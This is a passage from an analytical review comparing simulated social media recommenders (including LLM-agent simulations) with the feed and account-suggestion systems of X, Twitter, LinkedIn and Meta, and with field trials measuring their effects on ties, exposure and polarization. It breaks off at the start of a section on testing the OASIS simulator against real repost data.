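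Every feed holds ten messages. On the simulated TikTok, a new message enters the feeds of all other users, while on Twitter it enters only those of the author's followers. Reddit users exchange messages through groups, and Facebook combines friends, groups and pages. The connections never change, so the experiment concerns only exposure, not ties. Each message has a random quality between −1 and 1, and agents reshare only messages whose quality exceeds their personal standard. The average quality in the table gives more weight to messages that more agents saw.

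| Simulated platform | Connections per account | Messages seen by anyone, newest first | Messages seen by anyone, most reshared first | Average quality, newest first | Average quality, most reshared first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.2 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Facebook | About 180 | 8.8% | 5.0% | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Twitter | About 230 | 7.5% | 3.5% | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| TikTok | 9,999 | 16.9% | 0.2% | 0.38 | 0.03 |

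On the simulated Twitter, popularity ranking concentrated attention. Among messages that anyone saw, the average number of viewers rose from 43 to 180, but the geometric mean, which is closer to the figure for a typical message, fell from 16 to 10. Average quality improved slightly because agents reshare only messages that meet their standards, so a message with many reshares is probably good. In Morini and colleagues' simulation, agents react at random, so popularity does not indicate quality.

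On the simulated TikTok, the earliest messages filled every feed and stayed there. Each run produced about 4,460 messages, and one feed held roughly nine, or 0.2% of them. Later messages started without reshares, so they could not displace the earliest ones. The quality of what users saw therefore depended on luck. It ranged from −0.24 to 0.44 across the ten runs, close to the spread expected from averaging nine random messages in each run.

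Such a complete standstill requires a ranking that ignores how old posts are. In Morini and colleagues' platform-wide popularity feed, posts expire, so new ones can reach users. The simulated TikTok also gives everyone the same ranking, so the result is weak evidence about a personalised feed, in which different users could see different early messages.

Saeed and colleagues conclude that the ranking has no effect on Reddit because groups limit how far messages can travel. However, their simulated Reddit has only 2,000 group memberships for 10,000 users, so at least 80% of users belong to no group. Users who do belong to one would find an average of about nine original messages in their groups by the end of a run, and the feed has room for ten. The ranking therefore almost never leaves a message out, which probably explains why the two rankings produce practically identical results. The ranking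 might well have an effect in a busier simulated Reddit, with many messages for each place in the feed.

Saeed and colleagues argue that changing a platform's architecture improves information quality more than changing its algorithm. But their simulated Twitter and TikTok differ mainly in the candidate pool, which is followed accounts on Twitter and the whole platform on TikTok. A platform can change that pool by changing its recommender, without altering who follows whom. Ranking alone also determined whether users of the simulated TikTok saw 16.9% of messages or 0.2%. Saeed and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is decisive there, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that architecture matters more.

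## How real platforms recommend posts and accounts

A large platform has to fill a feed almost instantly from millions of recent posts. Running its best prediction model on all of them would take too long, so the recommender narrows them down in stages. Fast methods find a thousand or so candidates, rules remove unsuitable posts, and a slower model scores the rest. The platform then adds advertisements and account suggestions.

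X, formerly Twitter, is the best documented example because it has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. LinkedIn's feed has a similar first stage, which has drawn candidates from recent activity, trending posts, collaborative filtering and learned similarity searches.

### From hand-built features to a transformer

Twitter first published its recommendation code in March 2023. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes how that system worked. For each request, it collected about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from followed accounts. A simple statistical model, the Light Ranker, shortened the list. A neural network called the Heavy Ranker then predicted how likely the user was to like, repost, reply to or otherwise react to each remaining post. It used several thousand features describing the user, the author, the post and past engagement.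 Each post's final score was a weighted sum of these predictions, with a weight of 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

The 2023 code also favoured paying subscribers, multiplying their posts' scores by two to four. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warns against reading this as two to four times the audience, because a score affects reach only through a long feedback loop between users and the algorithm.

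In 2025 X updated its old recommender code and brought in Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the code backwards from the finished feed and found Grok involved in moderation, post labelling and ranking. They also cite Mark Zuckerberg's statement that Meta is merging language models with its recommenders, so X is probably not the only platform doing this.

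X soon replaced the old design. Musk said the feed has been "purely AI" since November 2025, according to Social Media Today. X published the new system in a separate repository on 20 January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that Musk promised updates every four weeks. X published major releases in May and August and was still changing the code in December.

In the repository's documentation, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), X states that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Engineers used to decide which facts about a user and a post might matter, and compute each one. The new model learns what matters from the sequence of the user's past actions. But the August release also contains SimClusters, a method from the old system that groups users into communities by whom they follow and finds posts that appeal to those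 communities. X has therefore changed how it ranks posts more than how it finds them.

### One refresh of the For You feed

When a user opens the feed, a component called Thunder supplies the in-network posts. It keeps recent posts from all users in memory and returns those by accounts the user follows.

Phoenix finds most of the rest. One of its two neural networks turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each post. Phoenix compares the two lists in the same way as Koley and Digrajkar's neural network and keeps the posts that match best. It can search millions of posts because it can prepare their lists in advance. OASIS matches users to posts in much the same way, but it compares the meaning of texts. Phoenix identifies posts and authors by scrambled ID numbers and learns from engagement, so it can match two posts that have nothing in common except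 their audience.

Filters then remove duplicates, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that contain muted words or come from blocked accounts. They also remove anything older than 48 hours.

Phoenix next ranks the remaining posts with a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. According to the documentation from May, the transformer predicts how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on a post. Besides likes, replies and reposts, these include following the author, lingering on the post, pressing "not interested", and muting, blocking or reporting. The transformer can compare each candidate with the user's history but not with other candidates, so a post's score doesn't depend on which other posts are being ranked. In MIDSim, a language model ranks the whole selection at once, so the other posts may affect how it evaluates each one.

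The program combines the predictions by multiplying each probability by a weight and adding up the results. X withheld the weights in January and published them in August. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the weights.

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
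| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening the post | 0.4 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting | −234 |

Suppose Phoenix predicts that a user will like a post with probability 10%, reply with probability 1% and press "not interested" with probability 0.1%. The post's score is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.043, or about 0.057. A second post has a 15% chance of a like, the same chance of a reply and a 0.3% chance of "not interested". It scores 0.075 + 0.05 − 0.130, or about −0.005, so it ranks lower even though the user is more likely to like it.

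The day after the release, X explained that the weights apply to one viewer's predicted behaviour, not to a post's total likes and reports, and that reports are on average over a thousand times rarer than likes. Many readers had concluded that one report would cancel 468 likes. A post with a 10% chance of a like would typically have at most a 0.01% chance of a report. A 0.01% chance of a report takes 0.023 off the score, while a 10% chance of a like adds 0.05.

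Posts from unfollowed accounts then have their scores multiplied by 0.75, so they need an original score a third higher to rank equally with posts from followed accounts. Scores for further posts by the same author are reduced by increasing amounts, down to a quarter of their original value. Another program then moves similar posts apart.

X also gives small accounts some exposure. In August, the settings moved posts towards the 15th or 16th place in the feed if they were less than a day old, had fewer than 1,000 views and came from accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. Some details varied with the user's experimental group.

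Finally, the program removes posts that break certain rules and inserts advertisements and suggested accounts to follow. Some safety labels, such as those for spam or malicious links, keep a post out of strangers' feeds, but the author's followers can still see it. An author may therefore keep getting reactions from followers but stop reaching anyone new.

These settings change often. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's account of the code in early December 2026, that the "not interested" weight has changed four times since August, from −43.2 to −55.72. The weight of a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times. Mick also reports that the help for new posts now covers accounts with up to 50,000 followers, and that X has begun labelling posts that solicit replies. These posts are supposed to get no credit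 for predicted replies, but Mick could not confirm from the public code that this rule is active.

### What X has not published

CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* noted that the code lacked key parameters, model weights and data in 2023. In the 2025 version of that code, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running system depended on something missing from the release, such as a model, a list of labels or a setting. Most of these gaps mattered, because the parts that were hardest to inspect decided which posts to remove and how to rank the rest. The release also contained 36 references to settings in code that no longer ran, which could be mistaken for further gaps.

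The January 2026 release drew similar criticism. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* questioned whether the release would provide clarity, because it lacked the training data and the finished model. The May release added a small trained version of Phoenix, and the August release added the code X uses to train the full version, with artificial data for experiments.

The full model and the real training data remain private. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, lists other omissions, including the advertising auction, the database of who follows whom, the instructions given to the Grok-based content checker and several cutoffs for safety labels. Knowing that a reply has a weight of 5 is of limited use without the model that predicts how likely a reply is.

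Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs. Musk promised in July to invite independent reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

The training code is probably more useful for simulation than the small trained model, because a model that recognises posts and authors by ID has learned nothing about simulated accounts. A researcher would have to train Phoenix on the simulated users' behaviour, and the result would depend on how realistic that behaviour is.

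### Simulators that copy the 2023 design

OASIS based its version of X on the system Twitter described in 2023, and it handles posts from accounts a user follows separately from other posts. Its formula of recency, audience size and similarity was a drastic simplification even of the 2023 system, which ranked posts by users' predicted reactions.

To study why posts linking to unreliable sources spread so well, Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 system much more closely, including the Heavy Ranker's predictions and the weighted sum, and calibrated their simulation with posts from the 2024 American election. In a weighted sum, more of one reaction can make up for less of another. At the 2023 weights, a 27% chance of a like adds as much to the score as a 1% chance of a reply. Among posts with equal total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement with posts linking to unreliable sources and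 46% with posts linking to reliable ones. Likes and reposts can therefore offset the lower share of replies in the scores of posts linking to unreliable sources.

Changing the weights barely reduced the advantage of unreliable sources in the simulation, and sometimes increased it. Holding back posts that were unlikely to attract replies or quotes reduced that advantage considerably, without reducing overall engagement. The result held in 46 checks, but it depends on treating replies as a sign of thought. A rule that requires replies would also let through posts that provoke angry replies, as many posts did in the 2023 simulation by Törnberg and colleagues.

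Li and Gao acknowledge that X has since replaced the system they rebuilt. They chose the old one because it was running when their users wrote the posts, which makes it the right choice for explaining data from 2024. A simulation meant to predict the current feed needs the newer design. X has changed the candidate search, the prediction model and the adjustments afterwards, but it still uses a weighted sum. Li and Gao's main argument therefore still applies, although under the August weights a 10% chance of a like counts as much as a 1% chance of a reply.

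### Who to Follow

Twitter's account recommender was at first simpler than its feed. *WTF: The Who to Follow Service at Twitter* (Gupta, Goel and colleagues, 2013) describes a first version that kept the whole follow graph in one server's memory. It ran SALSA, the score-passing method introduced earlier, starting from about 500 accounts that were close to the user in the network. The engineers called these accounts the "circle of trust".

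The scores are defined circularly. An account is worth suggesting if people like the user follow it, and people are like the user if they follow accounts worth suggesting. One calculation therefore produces both a list of accounts that might interest the user and a list of users with similar interests.

Twitter's engineers later went beyond network structure, combining candidates from many methods and ranking them with models trained on which suggestions users had accepted. They also measured whether users engaged with accounts after following them, since a follow without engagement is of little value to a platform.

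The 2023 code release contained a later version of the service. Like the feed, it collected candidates from several sources, removed unsuitable ones and ranked the rest with a trained model. The score was a weighted sum of the probability that the user would follow a suggested account and the probability that they would engage with it after following. Studies by Cinus, Fabbri and Ferrara, each with colleagues, all simulated SALSA, so their results concern the oldest documented version of Twitter's recommender.

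A recommender trained on which suggestions users accept could produce more segregation than these simulations suggest. In the earlier example with two groups, 86% of new ties stayed within the user's own group, but the recommender didn't take into account users' threefold preference for that group. A recommender that had learned this preference and could suggest only three accounts at a time could choose all three from the user's own group, which would raise the share to 100%.

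### People You May Know

LinkedIn's "People You May Know" suggests connections that both members have to approve. Friends of friends are an important source of candidates, but LinkedIn also has its members' work and education histories, so it can suggest two former colleagues to each other even if they share no connections.

Because ties are mutual, a suggestion creates a tie only if the member sends an invitation and the other person accepts it. A natural score is the product of the two probabilities. Suppose a member has a 0.30 probability of inviting a famous executive, who has a 0.05 probability of accepting, and a 0.10 probability of inviting a former colleague, who has a 0.70 probability of accepting. The scores are 0.015 and 0.07, so the colleague ranks first. In simulations of one-way follows, popular accounts cannot decline, so these simulations will probably overstate how much such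 a recommender concentrates ties on them.

People also tire of repeated suggestions. Using LinkedIn data, Lee, Lakshmanan and colleagues (2014) found in *Modeling Impression Discounting in Large-scale Recommender Systems* that the more often members had passed over a suggested person, the less likely they were to send that person an invitation. The researchers therefore proposed lowering the person's score with each showing. In Koley and Digrajkar's model, by contrast, an agent is as likely to follow an account at the fifth encounter as at the first. Repeating a suggestion is therefore far more effective in the model than it appears to be with people.

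### Modelled and real recommenders compared

The table compares the usual practice in simulations with that of deployed systems. The last column gives the likely error in the simulated result, where its direction can be worked out.

| | Usual simulation | Deployed recommender | Simulated result it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | One quantity, such as popularity or similarity | Many predicted reactions; for accounts, acceptance and later engagement | Segregation probably too low, if users prefer similar people |
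| Candidate pool | Every post on the platform, or friends of friends | Posts from several searches; accounts from the network, workplaces and other sources | Number of separate network pieces probably too high |
| Signals | Ties, opinions, topics or likes | Long histories of individual behaviour | Direction unknown |
| Negative feedback | Usually none | Heavy penalties for predicted hiding, muting, blocking and reporting | Exposure to abuse probably too high; segregation unknown |
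| Learning from behaviour | Mostly fixed formulas | Models trained on users' past reactions | Inequality between authors, direction unknown |
| Retraining | None, or on a fixed schedule | New training data, plus frequent changes to the weights by staff | Lasting effects of early events, direction unknown |
| Commercial and safety rules | None | Advertisements, paid boosts, limits per author, help for new authors, safety labels | Coverage probably too low; inequality depends on the rule |
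| Scale | Often 100 to 10,000 agents | Hundreds of millions of accounts | Segregation from account suggestions probably too low |

Negative feedback may be the most serious omission from simulations. At the August weights, one more "not interested" per 1,000 viewers cancels the effect of 86 more likes. If users dismiss political opponents' posts even slightly more often than their own side's, the ranker will learn to hide those posts, even if users like them nearly as much. If users mainly dismiss insults, whichever side wrote them, the same penalty makes the feed more civil without separating the two sides. When simulated agents can only like, comment, repost or follow, the recommender has no data from which to learn either pattern.

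The penalty could also weaken a result from Törnberg and colleagues, in which agents' angry replies pushed offensive posts up the ranking. On X, a predicted reply still raises a post's score, but a 1% chance of a reply adds only 0.05. A little more than a 0.1% chance that the user marks the post "not interested" would cancel that increase.

Feeds that rank the whole platform by popularity, and so leave most posts unseen, are the least realistic of the common models. X predicts each user's reactions separately, so two users can see entirely different posts, as they can with collaborative filtering. X's help for new posts should raise coverage further. Attention on X may still be uneven, because a post that almost everyone likes will have a high predicted score for almost everyone, and according to Mick, early likes help decide which new posts X tries out on strangers. Luck can therefore decide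 which small accounts get noticed.

Simple filters matter too. X's 48-hour limit would have ended the standstill on Saeed and colleagues' TikTok-like platform, and the filter that removes posts already seen would have ended it after one viewing.

X's ranker also includes a term for predicted follows, which the feed formulas in OASIS and Y Social lack. The term favours posts by authors whom the user doesn't follow yet but is likely to. A predicted follow has eight times the weight of a predicted like, but follows are much rarer, so the term will be small for most posts. Simulations without it probably understate how many ties a feed creates. Whether the additional ties would increase segregation depends on whom users follow.

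For account suggestions, it is clearer which way a simulation's smaller scale skews the results. A real recommender can keep suggesting like-minded strangers for years, but a small simulated network runs out of them, and users with different views then mix in ways that would not happen on the platform.

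## What measurements on real platforms show

A few studies have measured how real users' ties or feeds changed when someone altered their recommendations. The table lists the ones closest to the simulated experiments. The last study used advertisements instead of a recommender to ask people to follow particular accounts.

| Platform and year | What changed | Who was included | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
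| Twitter, 2010 | Launch of "Who to Follow" | All users | Four weeks before against four weeks after |
| LinkedIn, 2015 and 2019 | Settings of "People You May Know" | Over 20 million members | Random groups |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Newest-first feed instead of the ranked one | American adults who accepted an invitation | Random groups, three months |
| X, 2023 | Algorithmic or newest-first feed | 4,965 active American users | Random groups, seven weeks |
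| X, 2025 | Advertisements for health accounts | Followers of accounts that spread health misinformation | Random groups, three days |

### Twitter before and after "Who to Follow"

Twitter introduced its account suggestions on 30 July 2010 and extended them to all users within about a week. It released no other major product at the time, so Su, Sharma and Goel (2016), in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, could treat the launch as a natural experiment. Users formed an average of 7.7 million new ties a day in the four weeks before the launch and 9.5 million a day in the four weeks after the rollout, a reported increase of 22%. These counts include only ties that still existed in August 2011, so the extra ties were still in place about a year later.

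The mix of new ties changed only slightly. The last column of the table gives an estimate of what the extra ties were like, assuming that users would otherwise have kept forming 7.7 million ties a day of the same kinds as before.

| New ties that | Before | After | Extra ties, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close at least one triangle | 72% | 75% | Roughly 90% |
| Go to accounts with over 10,000 followers | 25% | 29% | Roughly 45% |
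| The other user returns | 38% | 36% | Roughly 25% |

This supports the prediction that friend-of-a-friend suggestions close triangles. The median number of triangles closed by a new tie also rose, from five to seven. But nearly three quarters of new ties closed a triangle even before Twitter began suggesting accounts. Veider and colleagues' free-choice baseline therefore has much less triadic closure than Twitter had without recommendations.

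It is also unclear whether the network as a whole became more clustered. A new tie to an account with a million followers may close a few triangles, but it creates about a million connected triples, nearly all open. Transitivity, the clustering measure many simulations report, could therefore have fallen even though more new ties closed triangles.

### Why large accounts gained most

After Twitter launched its account recommender, accounts of all sizes gained followers faster. The daily gain rose by roughly 15% for accounts with fewer than 10,000 followers and by about 50% for those with over 100,000. In simulations, Fabbri, Ferrara and their colleagues likewise found that most account recommenders favour popular accounts. However, Twitter's recommender did not have to suggest popular accounts disproportionately often to increase their growth more than that of smaller accounts.

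Su and colleagues analyze a simple version of the recommender, which takes two random steps from a user through a network with random ties. They prove that the probability of ending at account *j* is almost exactly *d*ⱼ/*E*, where *d*ⱼ is the account's number of followers and *E* is the number of ties in the network. If users accepted all suggestions equally often, every account would grow by the same percentage, leaving inequality unchanged. In Twitter's records from October 2015, the largest accounts received fewer suggestions per follower than this formula predicts, probably because Twitter had deliberately reduced how often it suggested them.

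Large accounts saw a bigger percentage increase in growth because their ordinary growth was slow. Before the launch, accounts with over a million followers grew by about 0.1% a day, compared with 0.3% for accounts with 100 to 1,000. If suggestions added 0.05% a day to both, the large accounts' growth would increase by half and the small accounts' by a sixth, close to the measured 50% and 15%.

Users accepted suggestions for the most popular accounts at more than three times the average rate. GPT-3.5 agents had a similar preference when De Marzo and colleagues showed them how many ties each account had. In Fabbri and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, acceptance depended at most on a suggestion's position in the list.

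Even after the launch, the largest accounts had the lowest percentage growth. The recommender therefore seems to have slowed, but not reversed, a gradual levelling of follower counts among existing accounts. Fabbri and colleagues' simulated network became more unequal than it was at the start, but it had no ordinary growth to reduce inequality. The same kinds of accounts benefited from recommendations in the simulation and on Twitter, but the two results may differ on whether a platform becomes more unequal over time.

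In Zhang and colleagues' model, friend-of-a-friend suggestions can reduce inequality at first but increase it in the long run. The initial reduction doesn't fit Twitter, where large accounts gained most within four weeks. Testing the long-run prediction would take years, and Su and colleagues doubt that anyone could isolate the recommender's effect when so much else changed over that time. They also point out that some of the extra ties would probably have formed later anyway.

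Su and colleagues describe a similar result from IBM's social network SocialBlue. Daly and colleagues divided its users into groups of about 600 and showed each group suggestions from one of four algorithms. Popular users again benefited disproportionately from friend-of-a-friend suggestions.

### What suggestions can and cannot change

LinkedIn varied its suggestions at random. In its experiments, different members received different versions of "People You May Know", which gave shared contacts more or less weight. A later analysis measured the strength of each new tie as

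*M*/(*D*₁ + *D*₂ − *M* − 2)

where *M* is the number of contacts the two members share and *D*₁ and *D*₂ are their total numbers of contacts. This is the Jaccard similarity used in simulated recommenders, leaving out the two members themselves.

In LinkedIn's experiments, some versions of the recommendation algorithm led members to form more weak ties, and others led them to form fewer. Several also changed the total number of ties. These results confirm the assumption in simulations that a platform can reshape its users' networks by adjusting its algorithm.

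The analysis was about jobs, so it has no results on transitivity, inequality or segregation to compare with the simulated ones. It found that moderately weak ties, measured by shared contacts, were the most likely to lead to a job at the contact's employer. Simulations in which all ties deliver posts equally well leave out such differences between ties.

People can also ignore suggestions. In *Follow Nudges without Budges*, Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025) showed advertisements to X users who followed one of five prominent spreaders of health misinformation. The advertisements asked them to follow either the CDC (the American public health agency) or Those Nerdy Girls (a group of scientists). Only 1.04% of 28,582 exposures led to a click. The researchers could count follows only for the scientists, who gained about three followers from 14,471 exposures.

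In Koley and Digrajkar's model, an agent has a 27% chance of following an account with which it has no shared interests or past contact. This figure isn't directly comparable with the one from the advertisements, because a user may scroll past an advertisement without reading it, while the agent always makes a decision. The users who were shown the advertisements were probably also unusually hard to persuade. Still, the advertising result is discouraging for remedies that depend on people following accounts they disagree with, such as the one Cinus and colleagues tested.

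Suggestions from the platform itself can have much larger effects. In *Recommendation systems on social networks*, Su (2018) describes a randomised experiment with "Who to Follow" that drastically changed individual users' networks.

### Whom X users followed after switching feeds

A feed can also change whom people follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned participants to X's algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to use it. Before the trial, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. At the end, they collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed.

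| Feed before the trial | Feed during the trial | Conservative accounts | Political activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 11.7% | 14.4% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 9.8% | 12.5% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 10.0% | 11.8% |

The paper describes these percentages as the likelihood of following any such account, but they are more likely to be average shares of the accounts each person followed. The paper labels the corresponding regression results as shares, and a yes-or-no measure would have much wider confidence intervals in groups of fewer than 300 people.

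Among participants who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised the figure for conservative accounts by 3.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.0). The figure for activists rose by 2.3 points (−0.1 to 4.8), which was statistically significant only after adjustment for participants' characteristics. This increase came entirely from conservative activists. The figures for liberal accounts and news outlets did not change significantly.

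This supports models such as Zhao and colleagues', in which the feed affects which accounts agents follow.

Switching the algorithm off made no detectable difference to whom people followed. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that users keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm. However, they collected the lists of followed accounts only once, so they inferred this from differences between groups and did not observe whether anyone unfollowed an account. Nobody in the trial had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The conclusion is still plausible because earlier research, cited by Kurek and colleagues, shows that people rarely unfollow accounts. That research also casts doubt on simulations in which agents drop an old tie whenever they form a new one.

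Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the posts each type of feed would show them. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who were switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who were not. X's chronological feed depends on whom a user follows, so the algorithm would keep affecting what these users saw after they stopped using it. This is the closest match in these studies to a simulated prediction of lasting effects through ties, such as the one Zhang and colleagues' model makes for account recommendations.

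People who stayed on the algorithm did not end up following more conservative accounts than people who left it, so most of the change in whom people follow may happen soon after they start using the algorithm. Alternatively, people who choose the chronological feed may react differently. They were older and more often had a college education. Gauthier and colleagues found similar effects on attitudes after reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics, but they could not rule out differences they had not measured.

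The trial took place before X introduced its current recommender, so the effects may be different today.

### Exposure to one's own side

None of these studies measured whether account suggestions separate political camps in the follow graph, so they can't resolve the conflicting simulation results on segregation. The feed trials do show how ranking affects users' exposure to each side.

On X, the conservative share of political posts was higher in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed, rising from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. The algorithm therefore did not simply give people more of their own side. For posts by political activists, however, it favoured the reader's own side in both groups.

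The algorithm also favoured popular posts. The median post had 933 likes in the algorithmic feed and 40 in the chronological feed. Simulations of popularity ranking would predict this difference, although some posts may have many likes because the algorithm had already shown them widely.

Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to test chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram from 24 September to 23 December 2020. They recruited participants through invitations at the top of users' feeds and randomly assigned them to the chronological feed or the usual algorithmic one. Iyer (2023) summarises the design and results in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

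On Facebook, politically like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what people saw in the algorithmic feed and 48.1% in the chronological one. Sources on the other side supplied 20.7% and 18.7%. The algorithm showed more content from both sides but hardly changed the balance between them. In each feed, people saw about 2.6 times as much from their own side as from the other, and applying the E-I index formula to these shares gives −0.44. Larooij and Törnberg's chronological feed also did not reduce segregation, although they measured ties rather than exposure.

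The pattern may differ for political posts. According to *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a supplementary result from the same trial shows that the algorithm reduced exposure to political content from like-minded sources, compared with the chronological feed.

Another study in the Meta project used the potential audience of each political news story as its baseline, not a chronological feed. Among 208 million American Facebook users, it found that the people who saw a story were more segregated by ideology than the people who could have seen it. This seems to show the opposite, but the apparent effect of ranking depends on the baseline, as it does in simulations. Iyer also reports that posts from Pages and Groups were much more segregated than posts from friends, so a simulation with only one kind of tie will miss part of the pattern.

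The chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarization, but critics have questioned the trial's comparison. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its algorithm during the experiment. The changes were meant to limit misinformation after the election, and Guess and colleagues did not report them.

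Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% around the time of the emergency changes. If the share in the trial's algorithmic feed fell by the same proportion because of these changes, then without them it would have been only about 22% lower than in the chronological feed. This estimate is rough because the studies defined untrustworthy content differently and did not cover exactly the same period. The changes may also have affected other results, such as exposure to partisan news.

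Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports that, after the criticism, *Science* published an editorial warning that Meta's emergency measures may have affected the paper's conclusions. Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation for the lack of political effects. Switching an algorithm off does not remove the ties it has already helped to create, and the Meta trial did not test switching it on.

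A trial published in *Science* in 2025 did find an effect on polarization. Researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in X's feed, which changed participants' feelings towards the opposing party. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary on the trial from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, notes that field experiments on platform features generally need the platform's cooperation, which researchers rarely get. The browser extension made that cooperation unnecessary, but the trial's main result concerns attitudes, so it can't be compared with simulated effects on ties.

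### Why a trial on some users can miss network-wide effects

In the feed trials, a small share of users switched feeds and everyone else kept the feed they had. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) that such trials cannot reliably show how a feed change would affect a whole society. They compare them to an experiment on a power grid. If demand suddenly rises at a few substations, the rest of the grid compensates and nothing fails. If it rises at enough substations, the whole grid fails, including substations in the control group. Either way, both groups have the same outcome, so the experiment wrongly suggests that demand has no effect.

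Something similar could happen when posts spread. Suppose each reader passes a post to 1.2 new readers on average if everyone has an algorithmic feed, and to 0.8 if everyone has a chronological feed. If 1% of users switch to the chronological feed, the average falls only to 1.196, and posts can still spread widely among users in both groups. If everyone switches, a post that starts with one reader reaches about five people on average before it dies out. A trial with 1% of users would give little indication of this.

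Trial participants with a chronological feed still see posts that friends found through their algorithmic feeds and shared. Guess and colleagues named this as a possible reason their trial found no effect on attitudes.

Account suggestions also affect people outside the treated group. On LinkedIn, a member can accept an invitation from someone who received a different version of the suggestions, and their new tie can then lead to further ties in both groups. If extra followers make an account more visible, it becomes more visible to users in both groups, so comparing the groups would miss this part of cumulative advantage.

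A few weeks without an algorithm may not undo what it did over several years. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to people who stop using a language-learning app for a week. They will still speak the language, but that doesn't mean the app taught them nothing. Gauthier and colleagues' results fit this argument, since switching the algorithm on had effects that switching it off did not reverse.

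Twitter's launch of "Who to Follow" largely avoided spillover between groups, because everyone received suggestions at about the same time. But it had no control group, and Su and colleagues could measure only the short-term effects. A better design would assign whole circles of connected users to the same condition. Daly and colleagues came closer to this by giving each group at IBM a single algorithm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no randomised social media trial that assigned each participant to the same condition as all of their friends and family.

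A trial that finds no effect therefore doesn't refute a simulation in which the recommender changes for everyone, but it doesn't support the simulation either. For a fairer comparison, researchers could simulate the trial itself, changing the recommender for the same small share of agents over a comparable time. If the results didn't match the trial's, there would be less reason to trust the simulation's prediction for the whole network.

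## How simulations are calibrated and tested

Researchers can compare a simulation with reality in three ways. They can calibrate it by adjusting its settings until the output matches real data. They can check the calibrated model against data not used in calibration. Or they can change something in the simulation, such as the ranking rule, and see whether the effect matches that of the same change on real users. Claims about what recommenders do to ties and exposure depend on this last comparison, which is the hardest because it requires an experiment on people. Many studies with LLM agents do not make this comparison. According to the review *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, they often rely on output that looks plausible, or on measures only loosely connected to the mechanism under study.

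### Why a good fit is not enough

Suppose 80% of ties on a real platform connect members of the same party, and three simulations reproduce that figure exactly. The last column of the table gives each simulation's result after a switch to a recommender that shows both parties equally often.

| Simulation | Users' preference for their own party | How often the recommender shows the user's own party | Ties within parties | After the switch |
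|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four to one | As often as the other | 80% | 80% |
| B | Two to one | Twice as often | 80% | 67% |
| C | None | Four times as often | 80% | 50% |

All three would also match new data from any platform with the same kind of users and the same recommender. Researchers could tell them apart by changing the recommender, but not by collecting more snapshots of the network. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) makes the same point about simulations with LLM agents, where a pattern can appear without revealing which rule produced it. Simulated agents can also match people's results as a group without matching how individuals behave, as *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) describes for LLM agents.

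A simulation also needs to match how much people vary, not just the average person. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, warn that language models tend to act like one "average persona", and that researchers often fail to check whether their simulations have the variety their question requires. For example, if every user reposts a message only after seeing it from two friends, a message from a single person never spreads. If half the users need one friend and half need three, the average is still two, but the message can spread.

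### OASIS and real reposts

Yang and colleagues tested OASIS on 198 Twitter posts whose spread other researchers had recorded in datasets published in 2015 and 2016. Each case involved 100 to 700 users. The simulation covered the first 150 minutes and tracked how many users took part, the longest chain of reposts (depth), and the largest number of users at any one step of the chain (breadth).

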